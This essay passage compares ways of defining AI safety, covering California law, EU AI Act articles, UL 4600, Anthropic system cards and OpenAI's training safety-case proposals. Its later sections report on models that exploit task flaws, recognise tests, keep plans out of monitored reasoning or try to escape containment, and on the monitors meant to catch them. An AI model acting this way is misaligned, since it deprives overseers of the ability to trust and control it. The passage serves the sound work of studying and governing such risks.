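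California's law on the most advanced models sets the threshold for catastrophic risk much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI has to deal with that definition too, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both catastrophic risks under the Californian law and "systemic" risks under the EU AI Act. The gap between 50 people and thousands exists because legislators and a company drew the line in different places, not because they disagree about how models behave.

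Senior managers decide whether a model meets a company's standard. Under guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review the safety case for a training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but they all work for the company that wants the model.

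thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes don't all belong to one level of management. He also quotes a complaint by Sean Heelan that OpenAI treats its training as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks the company should guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and train only if it can keep that promise.

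thezvi's own position is less strict. He would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could afford to pay for it and did pay, but not if the damage might be unlimited. Paying would compensate the owner of a broken server, though it would do much less for people whose private data had been copied.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves OpenAI's safeguards. thezvi doesn't know whether the case has merit. If it succeeded, the third party would still need a standard for deciding whether the safeguards were good enough.

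### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act imposes duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which normally include software that helps to diagnose disease. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

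Four of the Act's articles draw on all three conceptions.

| Article | Main requirement | Conception | In the screening example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Mostly limits | List unfamiliar scanners as a hazard before a hospital buys one |
| 13: transparency | Let users interpret the output, and tell them the system's accuracy and limitations | Understanding | Name the scanners on which the supplier tested the AI |
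| 14: human oversight | Let people notice anomalies, ignore the output and stop the system | Mostly limits, with some understanding | Let a reader reject the AI's answer |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and cope with errors and attacks | Mostly performance, with limits as a backup | Publish the rate of missed cancers and provide a fallback |

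Article 9 puts the measures in much the same order as Leveson does. Suppliers should first remove or reduce risks through design, then control those they can't remove, and then provide information and training. Article 9 also requires them to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, which is a performance requirement. A supplier who followed these requirements carefully would probably have found the problem with the new scanner before the hospital did.

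Article 13 requires only a modest understanding of the system. A hospital must be able to interpret the AI's output and know where it is likely to go wrong, but the supplier doesn't have to explain the computation inside the network. The AI that relied on the clinic's marker might meet this requirement if its supplier didn't know about the marker. Its published accuracy would be correct for the test data, and the hospital would have no reason to distrust it.

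Article 14 names automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A reader's power to reject the AI's answer helps only if she uses it when the answer is wrong. If the AI wrongly labels a scan from the new scanner clear and she trusts it, she will miss the disease too.

None of the four articles sets a numerical threshold. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An AI that misses 8% of cancers might be accurate enough if the readers miss 10%, but not if a competing product misses 3%. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers's criticism that suppliers largely certify themselves. This criticism applies less to the hospital's AI than to, for example, a system that sorts job applications, because diagnostic software usually needs an outside assessor under the EU's medical-device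 rules.

Levy and Perl's statistical certificate would fill part of this gap by requiring an authority to publish a maximum failure rate. In the screening example, the authority would also have to say whether that rate applies to all patients together or to each scanner. If the maximum were 10%, the AI's failure rate would be within the limit across all patients but above it on the new scanner.

### A standard for self-driving vehicles

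Engineers' standards can be more specific about the argument a company must make. According to Valiaveedu's summary, UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a company to write a safety case and then use safety performance indicators to monitor departures from safe operation. The case covers subjects including risk assessment, software and interaction with other road users. UL 4600 sets no accident rate that a vehicle has to beat.

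The standard mostly treats safety as operation within limits, because the company must state what its argument depends on and check whether it remains true. Performance data and knowledge of how the software works can both serve as evidence in the argument. For the hospital, a useful indicator might be how often the AI and the readers disagree about scans from each machine. A sudden rise for one machine would suggest that the safety case no longer holds there, even before anyone knew whether the AI or the readers were right.

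Valiaveedu distinguishes two ways of defining safety, operability and functionality, which resemble two of the conceptions. Operability is deterministic. A system either meets an explicit requirement, such as switching on the ventilation when the temperature reaches a stated value, or it doesn't. Functionality is probabilistic. It is how likely the system is to do its job. He argues that engineers have usually judged software only by operability and should now judge AI by functionality too.

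He suggests estimating a network's failure probability separately for each range of inputs. For scanners, this would combine limits with performance. The hospital would record 30 misses in 950 for the known machines and 50 in 50 for the new one, and could then decide which to admit. A machine that nobody had tested would have no estimate, which is a good reason to exclude it for now.

### How AI companies judge their own models

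A general-purpose model has no list of scanners, so its developer has to decide what to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model acting against people's intentions. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties.

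Judging a new model against an older one resembles the performance conception, with the older model as the benchmark instead of a person. It saves work and is reasonable if the older model was assessed correctly, but it can repeat a mistake in that assessment. Suppose the hospital's supplier releases a new version that misses 28 cancers on known scanners and, like its predecessor, all 50 on the new scanner. Comparing the two versions would show a small improvement and no new problems.

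*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on an earlier Anthropic model, raises related doubts. Most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family as the model they assessed, so they may agree because they share its assumptions. The essay also argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised tests, and that monitors of written reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write down. The essay acknowledges that these criticisms don't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but they are a reason to be less confident in some of the conclusions. The interpretability evidence in Anthropic's recent system cards reflects the conception of safety as understanding.

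OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a different form of evaluation, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

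The safety cases described in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* support a decision to deploy a system. OpenAI's version applies during training, so much of it concerns keeping the model contained. It recommends isolated environments, teams that use recent versions of the model to search them for gaps, and live monitoring that can automatically pause a run before it does harm. These measures fit the conception of safety as operation within limits, with a monitor and a fallback.

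Other recommendations concern the model's behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and halt progress if that recognition reaches a set threshold. Measuring how often a model misbehaves is a performance test in which harm counts against the score, and the threshold keeps that test meaningful.

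OpenAI also recommends not showing a model's written reasoning to the automated graders used in training, so that the model doesn't learn to keep its plans out of that reasoning. This fits the conception of safety as understanding, because it preserves some evidence of why a model acts as it does, though less than Amodei asks for.

thezvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his objections is that OpenAI should count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when something prevents it. To someone who judges by limits, a blocked escape shows that the containment worked. To someone who wants to understand the model, the same event is evidence that it tries to escape, and the next version may be better at it. A developer should record both, because a count of successful escapes would stay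 at zero until the containment failed.

The September guidelines cover only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to the public. During training, when OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, it relies more on isolation and monitoring and allows no live internet access. As the model gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the product. This shift makes sense, because users want an agent that can reach the internet and their files. It also means tests of the model's behaviour have to be most trustworthy at the stage when the most people could be hurt.

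OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limiting capability itself. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, and that society should decide where to set the limit.

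Their proposal would set limits because understanding is lacking, and it would use a performance measure to show when a model reaches them. The main measure would be perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
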